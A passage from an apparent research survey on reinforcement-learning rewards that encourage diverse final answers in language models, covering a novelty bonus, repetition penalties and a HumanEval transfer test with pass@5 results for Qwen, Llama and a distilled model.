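Song and colleagues avoid the question of style by counting only final answers. In one of their methods, an answer that the model has given $n$ times to a question earns a bonus of $1/\sqrt{n}$, less a constant. With a constant of 0.5, the bonus is positive for an answer given fewer than four times and negative for one given more than four times. Another method penalises repeated answers within the same batch. Both methods improved accuracy and pass@k on competition mathematics. However, most new answers to a mathematics problem are wrong. Without the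 constant, the bonus helped in training but not consistently in tests. The methods don't use a discriminator, because the designers decided in advance which difference counts.

### A test on a different kind of problem

A higher pass@k on GSM8K is not evidence of robustness to a distribution shift. The 500 test problems were new to the models, but they came from the same collection as the training problems. Shah and colleagues did run one test with a real shift. They took the models trained on word problems and gave them HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, without further training. These are the pass@5 scores:

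| Model | Before training | Correctness reward only | Correctness reward and bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5–7B | 80.0% | 80.5%, 82.9% | 82.3%, 82.3%, 82.9% |
| Llama 3.1–8B | 72.6% | 67.0%, 72.6% | 68.3% |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 56.6% | 54.3% | 56.1% |

The bonus had no clear benefit. Qwen's best run with it only matched the best run without it, and Llama did worse than before training. Llama's pass@1 also fell, from 57.3% to 50.6%. The strategies had become distinct on arithmetic, but the reward did not require those differences to be useful for writing programs.
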